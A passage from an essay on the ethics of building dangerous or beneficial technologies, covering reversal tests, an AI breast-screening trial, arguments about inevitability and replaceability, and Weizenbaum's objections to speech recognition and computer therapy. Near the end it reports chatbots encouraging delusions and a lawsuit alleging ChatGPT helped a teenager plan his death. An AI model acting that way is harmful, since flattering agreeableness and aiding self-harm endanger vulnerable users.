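The last step allows for good explanations, and Bostrom and Ord discussed four. Evolution may already have produced the best value, as it probably has for the size of the heart relative to the body. The change may cost more than it is worth. They thought this was true of making everyone four inches taller, which would mean replacing clothes and buildings for no obvious benefit. The change may be too risky, or it may benefit only people who do not yet exist.

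They did not think any of these explanations held for a safe way of raising intelligence. Evolution limited the size of the brain partly because food was scarce and large heads made birth dangerous, and both problems are now much smaller. Schools would need to change their curricula only once, while the benefits would last. As for risk, the unforeseen effects might well be good, since an early hominid could not have foreseen music or medicine either. Existing people would benefit from the cures that cleverer people discovered.

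Their second version, the double reversal test, begins with a poison that gets into the water supply and causes mild brain damage. Doctors give everyone a permanent gene therapy that raises intelligence just enough to cancel the damage. Years later the poison is about to disappear, which will leave people cleverer than they were at the start. Almost nobody would want to put more poison in the water to prevent this. Bostrom and Ord concluded that the higher level of intelligence must be better, so using the therapy would have been good even without the poison.

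The thought experiment is persuasive, but poisoning people is wrong, which is a separate reason not to put poison in the water. Bostrom and Ord acknowledged that acting and allowing might differ morally and said they were comparing only consequences. It might be fairer to ask whether we would be sorry if the poison happened to stay. I suspect most people would be, which supports Bostrom and Ord's conclusion about intelligence.

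Steve Clarke (2016) argued that the test needs modifying, that defenders of the status quo can meet its burden of proof in a way Bostrom and Ord missed, and that it is useful in fewer situations than they thought. One limit is that the test works only for quantities that can go up or down, such as intelligence or lifespan. It cannot be applied to mirror bacteria, because none exist and there cannot be fewer. The test also does not challenge people who would welcome a change in the other direction. For example, people who oppose building more hydrogen bombs usually want fewer of them. The test is therefore a good check on objections to enhancement, but it does little to shift the burden of proof for dangerous inventions.

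### What a Swedish screening trial can measure

AI-supported breast screening already exists, unlike the technologies in most arguments about forgone benefits, and a large trial makes it possible to estimate what a health service gives up by not using it. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on 105,934 Swedish women who were randomly assigned to one of two screening methods. In the standard method, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other, software assigned each mammogram to one or two radiologists and helped them spot cancers.

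Screening with AI detected 80.5 per cent of cancers, against 73.8 per cent without it, and healthy women were no more likely to get a false alarm. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reports that, in the same comparison, radiologists using AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 without it, and did 44 per cent less reading. If the same difference held elsewhere, a country that screened a million women a year without AI would find about 1,400 fewer cancers at screening than it would with AI.

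That does not mean 1,400 more deaths. Each percentage is the share of diagnosed cancers that were found at screening. The rest are "interval cancers", which doctors diagnose between screenings. Interval cancers fell from 1.76 to 1.55 per 1,000 women, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If they had not fallen, the figure for AI would still have been 6.4 ÷ (6.4 + 1.76), or about 78 per cent. Most of the improvement therefore comes from finding extra cancers at screening, whether or not those cancers would ever have caused harm.

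The New Statesman (2025) argued that breast screening causes net harm, because for every woman it saves from dying of breast cancer, three others are diagnosed with a cancer that would never have troubled them. In *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel viewed the Swedish trial's results more favourably, because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. Kristina Lång, the trial's senior author, says in Live Science's *'A second set of eyes'* that the rate of interval cancers is a very good stand-in for deaths. But the trial did not establish that AI lowers that rate, and as Sánchez points out, it measured neither deaths nor overdiagnosis. A Barcelona radiologist also notes in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women shows that AI improves* (2026) that the trial tested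 only one AI system in one country.

The trial enrolled its first women in April 2021, and these results appeared in January 2026. Screening programmes that waited for them may have missed cancers in the meantime, which is the kind of harm Pinker had in mind. But without a trial nobody would have known whether the software helped, and a worse product could have missed more cancers than two radiologists did.

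### Whether harming is worse than failing to help

The claim that refusal has victims is strongest if letting people die is as bad as killing them. According to *Emerging ethical perspectives in the clustered regularly interspaced short palindromic repeats genome-editing*, Harris and Savulescu take this view because they are utilitarians, who judge acts by how much good they produce. Most people disagree. They think a surgeon may not kill a healthy person and use that person's organs to save five patients, even though all five die if the surgeon refuses. On this view, a scientist who declines to build something dangerous has not killed the people it might have saved.

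This defence works less well for a government that bans the technology, because a ban stops others who are willing to help. Holding back a lifeguard is worse than staying on the beach while a swimmer drowns, so a ban needs a better justification than a private refusal does. A ban may be justified if the help would endanger other people, just as the police may stop a lifeguard from driving through a crowd to reach the water.

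The people a technology puts at risk are often not the people who would benefit from it. Lederberg, who mostly agreed with Fletcher, insisted that researchers may not "exploit a few people, without their consent", in dangerous experiments for the sake of the many. Breast screening largely avoids this problem because each woman can decide whether the chance of an early diagnosis is worth the risk of an unnecessary one. An embryo cannot consent to being edited, and civilians attacked with a hydrogen bomb would have gained nothing from it.

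Bostrom and Ord had a good answer to the related worry that only rich people would benefit. They asked whether the world would be better if nobody had expensive AIDS drugs, given that some patients cannot get them. But a patient who goes without a drug is usually not harmed by someone else having it, so the answer does not apply when a technology endangers people who never get its benefits.

### Delay and catastrophe

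A society can recover from a delay but not from a catastrophe. For many of its members, however, the delay is also irreversible, because a patient who dies during a moratorium cannot benefit when it ends. Some people make the same argument against delaying superintelligence. Anyone deciding whether to delay a technology therefore has to weigh the number of people who would suffer in the meantime against the danger that the delay would avoid.

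In the earlier example of a technology that would do 10 units of good if safe and 200 units of harm if not, a 10 per cent chance of harm made waiting for research clearly better. If the chance is only 1 per cent, building at once has an expected value of 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 200, or 7.9 units. Waiting until researchers know the answer has an expected value of 9.9 units minus the harm done by the delay, so it is better only if that harm is less than 2 units. Pinker is right that caution does more harm than good when the danger is small enough and enough people are suffering in the meantime.

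A hospital can switch off bad screening software and go back to two radiologists, so a long delay after a good trial would be hard to justify. Mirror bacteria are at the other extreme because they could threaten humanity. Embryo editing falls between the two, because a mistake could ruin a child's life but would not threaten humanity.

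## The view that it will be built anyway

The arguments for banning a technology, waiting and pressing ahead all assume that people have a choice. Many people who think a technology is dangerous also think that somebody will build it whatever anyone else decides. If they are right, nobody has a duty to prevent it, because people can't have a duty to do something they are unable to do ("ought implies can").

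Humanity may be unable to keep nerve gas out of the world, even though any particular chemist can refuse to make it. So if a technology is inevitable, nobody has a duty to keep the world free of it, but inevitability alone does not make it permissible for a given laboratory to build it. The laboratory needs a further argument, usually that its refusal would make no difference.

### Why a ban might be impossible

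John von Neumann, a mathematician who worked on the hydrogen bomb and sat on the Atomic Energy Commission, accepted the saying in nearly its modern form. He wrote in *Can we survive technology?* (*Fortune*, 1955) that what could be done is "no index to what should be done". His example was climate control. He thought people would soon be able to melt ice sheets by spreading a thin coloured layer over them, and he remarked that making a new ice age to annoy others was not necessarily a rational programme. But he called banning particular technologies a "pseudosolution".

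He gave several reasons. The sciences depend on one another so closely that the only reliable way to stop one part of technological progress would be to stop all of it. Useful and harmful techniques are also hard to separate, and even military secrecy works for only perhaps five years. Harmful techniques have military uses, so a country could gain by breaking a ban, and the ban would have to be enforced worldwide. An authority strong enough to enforce it could exist only after the world had solved its international problems. Most important, he thought, a ban went against the whole spirit of the industrial age, and people would accept one only after the disasters it was meant to prevent had happened.

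Von Neumann's point about enforcement is his strongest, but it proves less than he thought. The treaty against chemical weapons has since come into force without a world government, and in 2023 the United States destroyed the last stockpile that any member had declared. Some governments have cheated, and chemists still know how to make nerve gas, but the treaty is evidence that a ban can greatly reduce the danger from a weapon. Von Neumann was more clearly right about invention, since nobody can inspect every laboratory for a new idea.

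His forecasts are a reason to be cautious about anyone's sense of what is inevitable. He expected people to intervene in the climate within a few decades and thought energy might be as free as air by then. Fabius Maximus' *One of humanity's greatest minds shows us the 21st century* (2018), a blog post that reprints the essay with comments, notes that scientists still cannot predict the effects of climate interventions in the detail he expected.

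Jacques Ellul, a French sociologist, gave a different explanation in *The Technological Society* (1954). He used "technique" to mean every method people choose for its efficiency, including methods of policing and advertising as well as machines. He thought technique spreads without anyone deciding that it should take over, because people repair the damage it does with more technique. In one of his examples, farmers in Brazil clear forests to grow sugar, and the rain washes away the soil. Experts then propose to control where people live and what they grow, which requires more officials and more police.

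The New Atlantis' *Confronting the Technological Society* grants that Ellul sometimes sounds fatalistic, as many critics have complained. Ellul denied being a fatalist. He said his forecast would come true if people gave up responsibility for their values, and that a general war, a widespread awakening or an act of God could prove it wrong. His account is also about technique as a whole, so a society that cannot stop looking for efficient methods could still do without any particular one, such as mirror bacteria.

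The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives the most exact version of this view in *The Future of Humanity* (2009). His "technological completion conjecture" is that unless scientific and technological development efforts "effectively cease", people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them. He reasons that neglected projects get easier as the science and technology around them improve. A project that needs a national laboratory today might need only a graduate student a century from now.

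Bostrom named two ways the conjecture could be false. Some capability might stay out of reach however long people tried, or people might never develop a technology they could have developed, even though research continued elsewhere. A permanent, successful ban would be an example of the second. Citing the conjecture as proof that such bans must fail is therefore circular, because their failure is part of what is being conjectured.

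Whether a ban can last depends on how the risk of a breach changes over time. If the risk stays at 1 per cent a year, the ban has a 37 per cent chance of surviving a century (0.99 to the power of 100) and less than a 1 per cent chance of surviving five centuries. If the risk starts at 1 per cent but falls by a tenth every year, perhaps because inspectors improve or people lose interest, the ban has about a 90 per cent chance of lasting for ever. Bostrom's argument is a reason to expect the risk to rise instead. That seems likely for anything a few people could make with ordinary equipment, and less likely for something that needs an enormous factory.

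The conjecture leaves a lot for people to decide even if it is true. It sets no date, and Bostrom noted that having a capability does not mean using it. He also thought the results might depend on the order in which technologies arrive. A world that gets a vaccine before an engineered germ is much better off than one that gets the germ first, although both end up with the same capabilities.

### "If I don't, someone else will"

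Arms dealers have long used the individual version of the argument. In *Selling Weapons to Oppressive Regimes*, the political theorist James Christensen mentions an allegation that Prince Charles defended visiting a Dubai arms fair by saying that if Britain did not sell arms, "someone else will". After police in Hong Kong used British tear gas on pro-democracy protesters in 2014, the British foreign secretary, Philip Hammond, called its origin "a rather immaterial point", since the police could have bought the gas from the United States.

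In *It makes no difference whether or not I do it* (1975), the British philosopher Jonathan Glover considered a scientist who takes a job making chemical weapons because another scientist would otherwise take it. Glover thought the scientist's argument was very hard to challenge, especially for people who, like him, judge acts only by their consequences. He accepted that an act that makes no difference is not wrong, but he thought such acts were rarer than they seem.

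In *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, William MacAskill (2013) explained that the difference a person makes in a job is what she achieves minus what her replacement would have achieved. If a charity doctor saves ten lives a week and her replacement would have saved nine, she makes a difference of one life a week, not ten. The same subtraction applies to harm. If an engineer at an oil company emits no more carbon than his replacement would have, he leaves nobody worse off by taking the job, and he can give his salary away.

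MacAskill's best example is Oskar Schindler, who ran munitions factories for the Nazis. He deliberately ran them less efficiently than another manager would have, and used the profits to save about 1,200 Jews. Almost everyone admires him for it. But the argument excuses Schindler because he used his position to do less harm than his replacement would have. It does not excuse someone who takes a job that endangers others and does it as well as possible. MacAskill also did not extend his argument to careers he called reprehensible, such as working as a hit man.

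The argument also fails if the replacement is not equivalent. Christensen notes in *Selling Arms and Expressing Harm* that an extra seller can lower the price of weapons, so that a regime buys more. An extra laboratory may likewise speed up a field by training people and publishing results. Exceptional scientists are especially hard to replace. If Bethe was right that the key idea for the hydrogen bomb came from a series of accidents, it might have taken years longer without Teller and Ulam.

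Even when the replacement is equally good, filling one job sets off a chain of replacements, as Todd (2012) points out in *Which ethical careers make a difference?* If a biologist refuses to work on a dangerous germ, the person who takes the post may leave a cancer laboratory, which then has to hire somebody else. Refusing therefore changes who works on what throughout the field, and the overall effect could be good or bad.

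A refusal can also influence other people. According to *Making No Difference* (2021), notes for a Pomona College ethics class, Glover called effects that feed on themselves "spirals". For example, a party that loses votes looks less worth voting for and so loses more. One scientist's resignation might similarly make the next one easier. Most resignations probably change very little, but a person deciding whether to resign has to count the small chance of starting a spiral.

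Suppose two companies are each ready to build a dangerous machine, and each correctly believes that if it refuses, the other will go ahead. Each can say that its own decision made no difference. That excuse may be sound for either company alone, but together they could have prevented the machine from being built. They therefore have good reason to seek an agreement, and a company that relies on the excuse while opposing any agreement is not really being forced by its rival to build.

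People who do not judge acts only by their consequences have further objections. The philosopher Bernard Williams imagined a soldier who will kill twenty villagers unless a traveller, Jim, shoots one of them. Many people think it is permissible for Jim to shoot. Christensen cites a variation by Victor Tadros in which the soldier will kill only one villager and offers Jim some jelly beans to do it instead. The villager is no worse off, but it still seems clearly wrong for Jim to accept. A company that builds something dangerous because a rival would, and keeps the profit, is uncomfortably similar to Jim if he accepts. One difference is that Jim intends the death, while the company may only foresee the harm.

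Christensen adds that a seller should have evidence that the buyer has another supplier. An official who approves a weapons sale without checking acts wrongly, even if it turns out that the buyer had one. So does a laboratory that assumes it has a rival without checking. Hammond had thought that sales of crowd-control equipment to Hong Kong did not matter because American tear gas was available, but Britain stopped licensing new sales in 2019 and then imposed an embargo.

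### What a year is worth

Often, builders who use this excuse can honestly claim only that someone else will build the technology later. The builder then brings the technology forward by, say, one year. If a medicine saves 50,000 lives a year, building it a year early saves 50,000 people, which is an enormous achievement but much less than the total the medicine will ever save.

The value of delaying a dangerous technology by a year depends mostly on how people would use that year. The technology in the earlier example does either 10 units of good or 200 of harm, so its expected value is −11 when the chance of harm is 10 per cent. If one more year of safety research cut that chance to 9 per cent, the expected value would be 0.91 × 10 − 0.09 × 200, or −8.9, an improvement of 2.1 units. If the good arrives evenly over fifty years, a year's delay loses at most 0.2 units of it. A laboratory that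 builds the technology a year before its rival therefore still does about 1.9 units of expected harm, though this is far less than 11.

If nobody would do safety research in the extra year, most of that harm disappears. People would still gain another year without the danger, which matters a lot if the danger is that everyone might die. A delay can also give politics time to change, as York hoped delaying the hydrogen bomb would have done. So "it was coming anyway" reduces a builder's responsibility, but how much depends on how long the delay would have been and what would have happened during it.

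### Technologies that nobody built

Bill Joy, a computer scientist and co-founder of Sun Microsystems, reached the opposite conclusion from von Neumann. In "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" (2000), he worried about genetic engineering, robots and tiny machines that might copy themselves out of control. Because he thought no shield could protect people from them, he wrote that "the only realistic alternative I see is relinquishment", by which he meant limiting the development of technologies that are too dangerous. He cited the agreements on nuclear and biological weapons as precedents, but their record is mixed, since the Soviet Union secretly expanded its biological weapons programme after promising to give such weapons up.

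In Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), the legal scholar Matthijs Maas listed technologies that people delayed, abandoned or never built, although they looked promising, and in many cases inevitable, at the time. By his count, governments undertook or considered some 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons today. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up radiological weapons, which would have scattered radioactive dust without a nuclear explosion. Nobody built Edward Teller's proposed 10-gigaton bomb, which would have been about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima.

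These cases refute the crude claim that people build whatever they can, but they are weaker evidence against the claim that somebody will. More than twenty governments stopped short of a nuclear arsenal, yet nuclear weapons still exist. Some of those governments could safely stop because an ally with nuclear weapons protected them.

Teller's giant bomb is a better example because nobody built it, but moral restraint may have had little to do with that. A 10-gigaton bomb would have had 200 times the energy of the largest bomb ever tested, which the Soviets exploded in 1961, but by DuBridge's two-thirds rule it would have destroyed only about 34 times the area. Using 200 of the smaller bombs would have destroyed more. Radiological weapons likewise had to compete with nuclear bombs that also spread radioactive dust.

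Maas acknowledged this difficulty. He called the items candidates and the research a work in progress, and said that cost, bureaucratic quarrels and political instability explained some of the cases. He also thought the list was probably too short, because a weapon that never got past a memo leaves few records, and because historians may assume that an abandoned project could never have worked when in fact someone chose to stop it. Those points are reasonable, but he built the list by searching for technologies that did not arrive, without a matching list of those that arrived despite attempts to stop them, so it can't be used to estimate how often restraint succeeds.

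The list also includes several delays that nobody chose, even though Maas defined restraint as a decision to hold back indefinitely. Weavers went without the flying shuttle for about five thousand years because no one had thought of it. English investors neglected mechanical sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them. Such cases count against technological determinism, the view that technology follows a fixed course. They are not evidence that people can stop a technology on purpose, although the sawmill case does suggest that believing in a ban can deter investors.

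### Japanese guns and electric cars

Maas's list includes a 250-year ban on firearms under the Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled Japan from 1603 to 1868. Noel Perrin popularized the story in *Giving Up the Gun* (1979), which describes how a country that had fought huge battles with guns went back to the sword. Later historians, including David Howell, have shown that there was no general ban. The shoguns restricted and registered guns, but farmers kept large numbers of them to protect crops from wild boar and deer.

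Japan largely stopped developing better guns for war. The shoguns had defeated their rivals at home, and for two centuries no foreign power threatened them. After American warships arrived in 1853, Japan rearmed quickly. The case therefore supports the claim that a government without serious rivals can hold back a military technology for a very long time, which is narrower than Maas's claim. It also partly supports von Neumann, who thought only an authority with no rivals could enforce a ban.

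The other disputed case is the electric car. In 1900 American manufacturers made about 1,600 electric cars, roughly as many as steam cars and more than petrol ones, but within a few decades electric cars had almost vanished. Maas attributes this to culture, because buyers saw petrol cars as more masculine and wanted to go touring. The historian Gijs Mom also thinks the petrol car's appeal as a machine for adventure mattered. But batteries were heavy, much of the countryside had no electricity, and Ford's Model T became steadily cheaper from 1908. These causes are hard to separate from the cultural ones, because a short range matters much more to a driver who wants to tour.

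Nobody decided to hold electric cars back, and they returned once batteries had improved. Neural networks, another of Maas's examples, also returned after decades in which most money and hardware went to other kinds of AI. Both returns are what Bostrom's conjecture predicts. The delays on the list show that a technology's timing can vary by decades or even centuries, which may matter a great deal, but in most cases the technology eventually arrived.

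### Where restraint is more likely

Maas linked past restraint by single countries or organisations to a few features: the project was long and uncertain with nothing to sell along the way, one institution controlled the whole line of work and could cancel it, or the public disliked the idea. Mirror bacteria have the first feature, and human cloning has faced strong public aversion. Control by one institution helps only if that institution wants to stop, and the American government went ahead with the hydrogen bomb programme it controlled.

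He found these features absent or weaker in AI, which he thought also lacked many of the features that have made international weapons bans possible. He still considered restraint worth studying as a backup, and suggested that laws could change how officials see AI or redirect investment in the hardware it needs. He wrote this in August 2022, a few months before ChatGPT's release. Commercial pressure has grown since then, because developers can sell each generation of models while they work on the next.

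Public aversion may be the easiest of these features to change. Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) discusses an October 2025 video in which Senator Bernie Sanders warned that AI could wipe out the working class. But his remedies in the video, including a 32-hour week and higher taxes on the wealthy, are ways of adapting to AI. The article criticizes the fact that even a radical critic talks about AI as a force acting on society from outside, while most scholars of technology think that society shapes what people build.

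### Who gains from talk of inevitability

Some critics think the claim that a technology is inevitable serves the companies that sell it. Shoshana Zuboff, in *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019), called this "inevitabilism" and argued that it hides the interests of the firms behind digital surveillance. Customers and legislators who believe a product is coming regardless are less likely to ask whether they want it.

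This is a good reason to check the claim, but it doesn't show the claim is false. Ellul and Sanders had nothing to sell. A better test is whether companies act as if they believe the claim. A company that really thought no law could stop a technology would have little reason to spend money fighting such laws. It could reply that a law might stop the company but not its foreign rivals, which is often true. But that argument is about competition, and an agreement that also bound the rivals would answer it.

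Believing that a technology is inevitable can also help bring it about. As Technology and Society recounts, Albert Einstein signed a letter in August 1939 warning President Roosevelt that a new kind of bomb might be possible and that Germany had stopped selling uranium from mines it had seized. The warning was reasonable given the evidence he had, and it helped start the American atomic bomb programme. Germany never made a sustained effort to build a bomb, and Einstein came to regret the letter. By May 1945 Germany had surrendered and no other country was close to having a bomb, but the Americans kept building theirs.

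## Is the saying too vague to decide a case?

People can stop or delay at least some technologies, so they need a way to decide which ones. Critics doubt that "just because we can doesn't mean we should" helps. They say it is a truism, has no standard for "should", and doesn't specify where to stop when a technology develops gradually.

### Three complaints

Almost nobody believes that being able to build something creates a duty to build it. Edward Teller wanted the hydrogen bomb because he feared a Soviet one, and Julian Savulescu defends embryo editing because it might prevent terrible diseases, so neither would feel refuted by the saying.

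But people can act on an inference that they would be embarrassed to defend. Oppenheimer came close to admitting this when he said that scientists go ahead with whatever is "technically sweet". Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, described a less obvious version of the problem in *On the Impact of the Computer on Society* (1972). Engineers ask whether something will work, and nobody gets round to asking whether it is good, though engineers rarely claim that whatever works is good. Faced with enormous data banks, he wrote, a simple man might ask "Do we need these things?", while a technologist asks what "electronic wizardry" would make them safe. If Weizenbaum was right, a truism can still be a useful reminder, but only for people who have forgotten to ask whether a technology is good, and in a public dispute everybody is already asking that.

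The saying's lack of a standard for what we should do is harder to excuse. Leon Kass and John Harris could both sincerely ask whether we should redesign our children. Kass would judge by human dignity and Harris by health and length of life, so they would reach different answers, and the saying gives neither of them a reason to change his mind.

The ethicist Roger Shinn used a series running from aspirin to genetic engineering to raise the problem of where to stop. Aspirin changes the body's chemistry for a few hours. A next step could be insulin, which replaces a hormone that a diabetic needs every day. A gene therapy can make a patient's own cells produce a missing protein for years, and an edit to an embryo could do the same for the patient's descendants. Anyone who accepts one step will find it hard to explain why the next is so different, and the saying applies equally to all of them.

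Shinn's series shows only that the boundary is blurred. Day turns into night gradually, but noon is still different from midnight. Lawmakers often draw a line somewhere in a blurred region, as they do when they set a speed limit, even though nothing special happens at that exact speed. The series also contains one fairly sharp step, between changes that end with the patient and changes that descendants inherit. Someone who wants to stop there still needs a standard to explain why inheritance matters so much.

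### Weizenbaum's two tests

Weizenbaum tried to supply a standard for computing. In 1966 he released ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist, mostly by turning the user's statements into questions. If a user typed that she was unhappy, ELIZA would ask why. According to The New Republic's *The Inventor of the Chatbot Tried to Warn Us About A.I.*, he considered it a gimmick and was astonished when his secretary, who had seen him build it, asked him to leave the room so she could use it in private. Some of his colleagues predicted cheap automated therapy for everyone.

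Joseph Weizenbaum's book *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) was partly a response to people's reactions to his chatbot ELIZA. The historian Zachary Loeb describes Weizenbaum's view in almost the words of the saying, writing that the proper question is whether computers should do certain things, not whether they could.

Weizenbaum named two kinds of project that scientists should refuse, one of which ought to cause "feelings of disgust in every civilized person". His example was a proposal to couple an animal's visual system and brain to computers. He also included any attempt to use a computer for work that depends on "interpersonal respect, understanding, and love", as he thought psychotherapy did.

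The other kind has "irreversible and not entirely foreseeable side effects", and his example was automatic speech recognition. He qualified this test. He wrote that scientists should avoid such projects, or at least think very carefully before starting them, and that they should drop a project altogether if it also met no "pressing human need", or only one that people could readily meet in some other way.

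The disgust test has the same weakness as Kass's appeal to repugnance, since a strong feeling does not show that something is wrong. Weizenbaum's own example is less convincing now, because scientists did connect monkeys' brains to computers, and their work led to implants that let paralysed people move a cursor or speak through a machine. Some people still object to the experiments because the monkeys suffer. That is a better reason than disgust, and their opponents can weigh it against the benefit to patients.

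### Buchanan, McCarthy and the inner voice

Bruce Buchanan, a computer scientist at Stanford, thought the second test would rule out far too much. In *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he objected that research on energy, communication or transport, and on "almost anything interesting enough to be applied in the next century", would have side effects that nobody could foresee. He noted that Weizenbaum had also attacked recombinant DNA research in a letter to *Science* that July. Within a few years, bacteria carrying a human gene were making insulin for diabetics.

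Buchanan's objection is decisive against the test as he quoted it, but he left out the qualifications. With them, Weizenbaum could allow research on energy or medicine because people urgently need both. But the test then no longer decides a case by itself, because somebody has to judge how urgent a need is and whether there is another way to meet it. People will disagree about this much as they disagreed about "should".

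Weizenbaum did not expect everyone to adopt his judgements, and wrote that they had "no moral force except on myself". The education writer Stephen Downes quotes this remark to explain why he finds the criteria weaker than the rest of the argument. Weizenbaum wanted other scientists to have the courage to say no when their inner voice told them that something was wrong. Buchanan replied that we don't know what another person's conscience tells him, so we are not necessarily safer because he has consulted it. He was also disturbed that Weizenbaum asked why anyone should have to explain a decision to stop dangerous research. If scientists gave no reasons for stopping or continuing, the public and its representatives could not make informed decisions.

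John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", reviewed Joseph Weizenbaum's *Computer Power and Human Reason* under the title "An Unreasonable Book". He thought that moralising invites abuse by people in authority when it is both vehement and vague. Weizenbaum had written that those who know who they are "do not need to ask what they should do". McCarthy found this menacing because he thought some priesthood would have to decide how it applied to a particular case.

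In *A Response to John McCarthy*, Weizenbaum (1976) called this the exact opposite of what he meant. He had complained that people constantly ask experts what to do, and he thought nobody needs their guidance on moral questions. He also denied being against technology. He wanted people to recognise what they lose through their commitment to it and to reduce the losses they find too great.

His answer works for an individual, because an engineer who thinks a project is wrong can resign without proving it to anyone. The answer does not work for a law or a research budget, because consciences differ and somebody has to settle the disagreement. McCarthy's fear of a priesthood was exaggerated, but a rule that people can apply only by consulting their own consciences does give an advantage to whoever claims the most moral insight.

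### Speech recognition after fifty years

In 1972 Weizenbaum asked whether people would use speech recognition "primarily to spy on private communications". His book added reasons to doubt that it would do much good. *And finally …*, a set of University of St Andrews lecture slides, lists several: the system might cost too much even for a large hospital, the Navy might use it to control ships by voice, and listening machines could monitor telephones. Weizenbaum thought that governments had refrained from monitoring most calls mainly because a human agent had to listen to each one, whereas a machine could pick out the interesting conversations.

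He was right about this. He had pointed out to McCarthy that the National Security Agency (NSA) was already using computers to sort telexes and cables leaving the United States, and he thought only technical limits kept it from doing the same with telephone calls. In May 2015 *The Intercept* reported, citing documents that Edward Snowden leaked, that the NSA had been turning recorded calls into rough text that analysts could search by keyword. Companies have caused trouble too. In January 2025 Apple agreed to pay $95 million to settle claims that its assistant Siri had accidentally recorded private conversations, though it denied wrongdoing.

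He was wrong about cost and need. Speech recognition now comes free with a phone, and it gives many disabled people help that few of them could afford to hire a person for. Someone who cannot use her hands can write by dictating. In 2019 Google released Live Transcribe, which shows the words of people nearby as text on the user's screen. Dimitri Kanevsky, a deaf scientist at Google, helped create it. A human captioner can be more accurate, but few deaf people can bring one to every shop and family dinner.

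Even Weizenbaum's critics missed this benefit. In *Weizenbaum book*, a review he sent to the *New York Times*, Lederberg (1976) agreed that such machines might make large-scale wiretapping irresistible, but said they might also free millions of typists from copying out other people's words. He did not share Weizenbaum's confidence in deciding which innovations are dangerous.

This case is the opposite of what the second test assumes. Weizenbaum foresaw the main harm very well, and the side effects he didn't foresee were largely good. These effects are also about as irreversible as the harm, since nobody could now withdraw the technology. A rule that counts unforeseen effects only as a reason to refuse is biased against building things whose uses nobody has thought of yet.

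Weizenbaum's verdict on speech recognition was probably mistaken. A spy agency had its own money and motives to develop it, so if university researchers had refused to work on it, they might have delayed captions more than automated wiretapping. It would have been better to build it and require a warrant to use it on private calls. Weizenbaum could fairly answer that secret agencies do not always obey such rules, and his answer would be much stronger in a country without independent courts.

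### Computer psychotherapy

McCarthy could not see what was wrong with psychotherapy by computer if it cured people. Weizenbaum replied that cutting nerve fibres in the front of the brain also "cures" certain mental disorders, but harms the patient. He compared the danger to what happens to some surgeons, who come to see everyone, including themselves, as objects after years of cutting and sewing. A surgeon needs some of that distance to operate, but a patient should never have to think of himself as a mere object, and Weizenbaum feared that treatment by a machine would necessarily teach him to.

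Researchers can more easily test whether a computer can relieve symptoms. In March 2025 Michael Heinz, Nicholas Jacobson and colleagues at Dartmouth published the first randomised trial of a therapy chatbot based on generative AI, called Therabot. They had trained it on conversations written to follow good clinical practice. They recruited 210 adults who had symptoms of depression or anxiety or were at high risk of an eating disorder. They gave 106 of them Therabot for four weeks and put the other 104 on a waiting list.

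| Average fall in symptom score | Therabot | Waiting list |
|---|---|---|
| Depression, after 4 weeks | 6.13 | 2.63 |
| Depression, after 8 weeks | 7.93 | 4.22 |
| Anxiety, after 4 weeks | 2.32 | 0.13 |
| Anxiety, after 8 weeks | 3.18 | 1.11 |
| Eating-disorder concerns, after 4 weeks | 9.83 | 1.66 |
| Eating-disorder concerns, after 8 weeks | 10.23 | 3.70 |

The three conditions are measured on different scales, so the numbers are comparable only within a condition. The depression scale runs from 0 to 27, and a 3.5-point difference between the groups is large for four weeks of treatment. Participants used Therabot for about six hours on average and rated their bond with it about as highly as patients usually rate their bond with a human therapist.

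A waiting list is a weak comparison, because people who get any attention tend to improve more than people who get none. The trial therefore doesn't show that Therabot is as good as a therapist. Staff also read the messages and stepped in 15 times over concerns about a participant's safety, and 13 times to correct something inappropriate that Therabot had written, such as medical advice. But Jacobson said that the United States has about 1,600 patients with depression or anxiety for every available provider, so for most of them the realistic alternative may well be a waiting list.

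Most people who confide in a chatbot use a general-purpose one, with no clinician monitoring the conversation. In June 2025 Jared Moore and colleagues at Stanford reported that leading models sometimes encouraged delusions when acting as therapists, probably because developers had trained them to be agreeable. That August the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had killed himself, sued OpenAI. They said ChatGPT had discouraged him from confiding in his family and helped him plan his death. OpenAI denied responsibility. In January 2026 Google and the chatbot company Character.AI agreed to settle lawsuits brought by several families whose children had died or harmed themselves.

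Lawsuits and settlements do not establish how often chatbots cause harm, or whether a particular death would have happened anyway. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15 per cent of its 800 million weekly users, or about 1.2 million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Nobody knows how many of them the chatbot helped or harmed, but with so many people at risk, even rare failures could lead to many deaths.

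Illinois came close to adopting Weizenbaum's verdict in August 2025, when it banned the use of AI to provide therapy, though therapists may still use it for tasks such as scheduling. Even if the law keeps companies from selling therapy bots, it can't easily stop lonely people from describing their problems to a general chatbot, which may be less safe than a supervised therapy bot. Requiring trials and human oversight fits the evidence better than a complete ban.

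This evidence would not have satisfied Weizenbaum, because a depression questionnaire does not measure whether patients have come to see themselves as machines. He might have found the strong bond with Therabot alarming. But he was predicting an effect on patients, and researchers could at least ask them about it. Until somebody finds the effect he feared, it seems wrong to deny people a treatment that relieves their depression.

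### Preferring the worse forecast

Weizenbaum's tests required people to recognise a bad project, but the philosopher Hans Jonas looked for a rule that would work even when they could not. In *Technology and Responsibility*, Jonas (1972) argued that traditional ethics had dealt with neighbours and near consequences, and that nobody blamed a person for what a well-meant act led to centuries later. The effects of modern technology spread over the whole planet, accumulate, and cannot be undone, and our ability to predict them lags behind our ability to cause them. Jonas concluded that "ignorance of the ultimate implications becomes itself a reason for responsible restraint".

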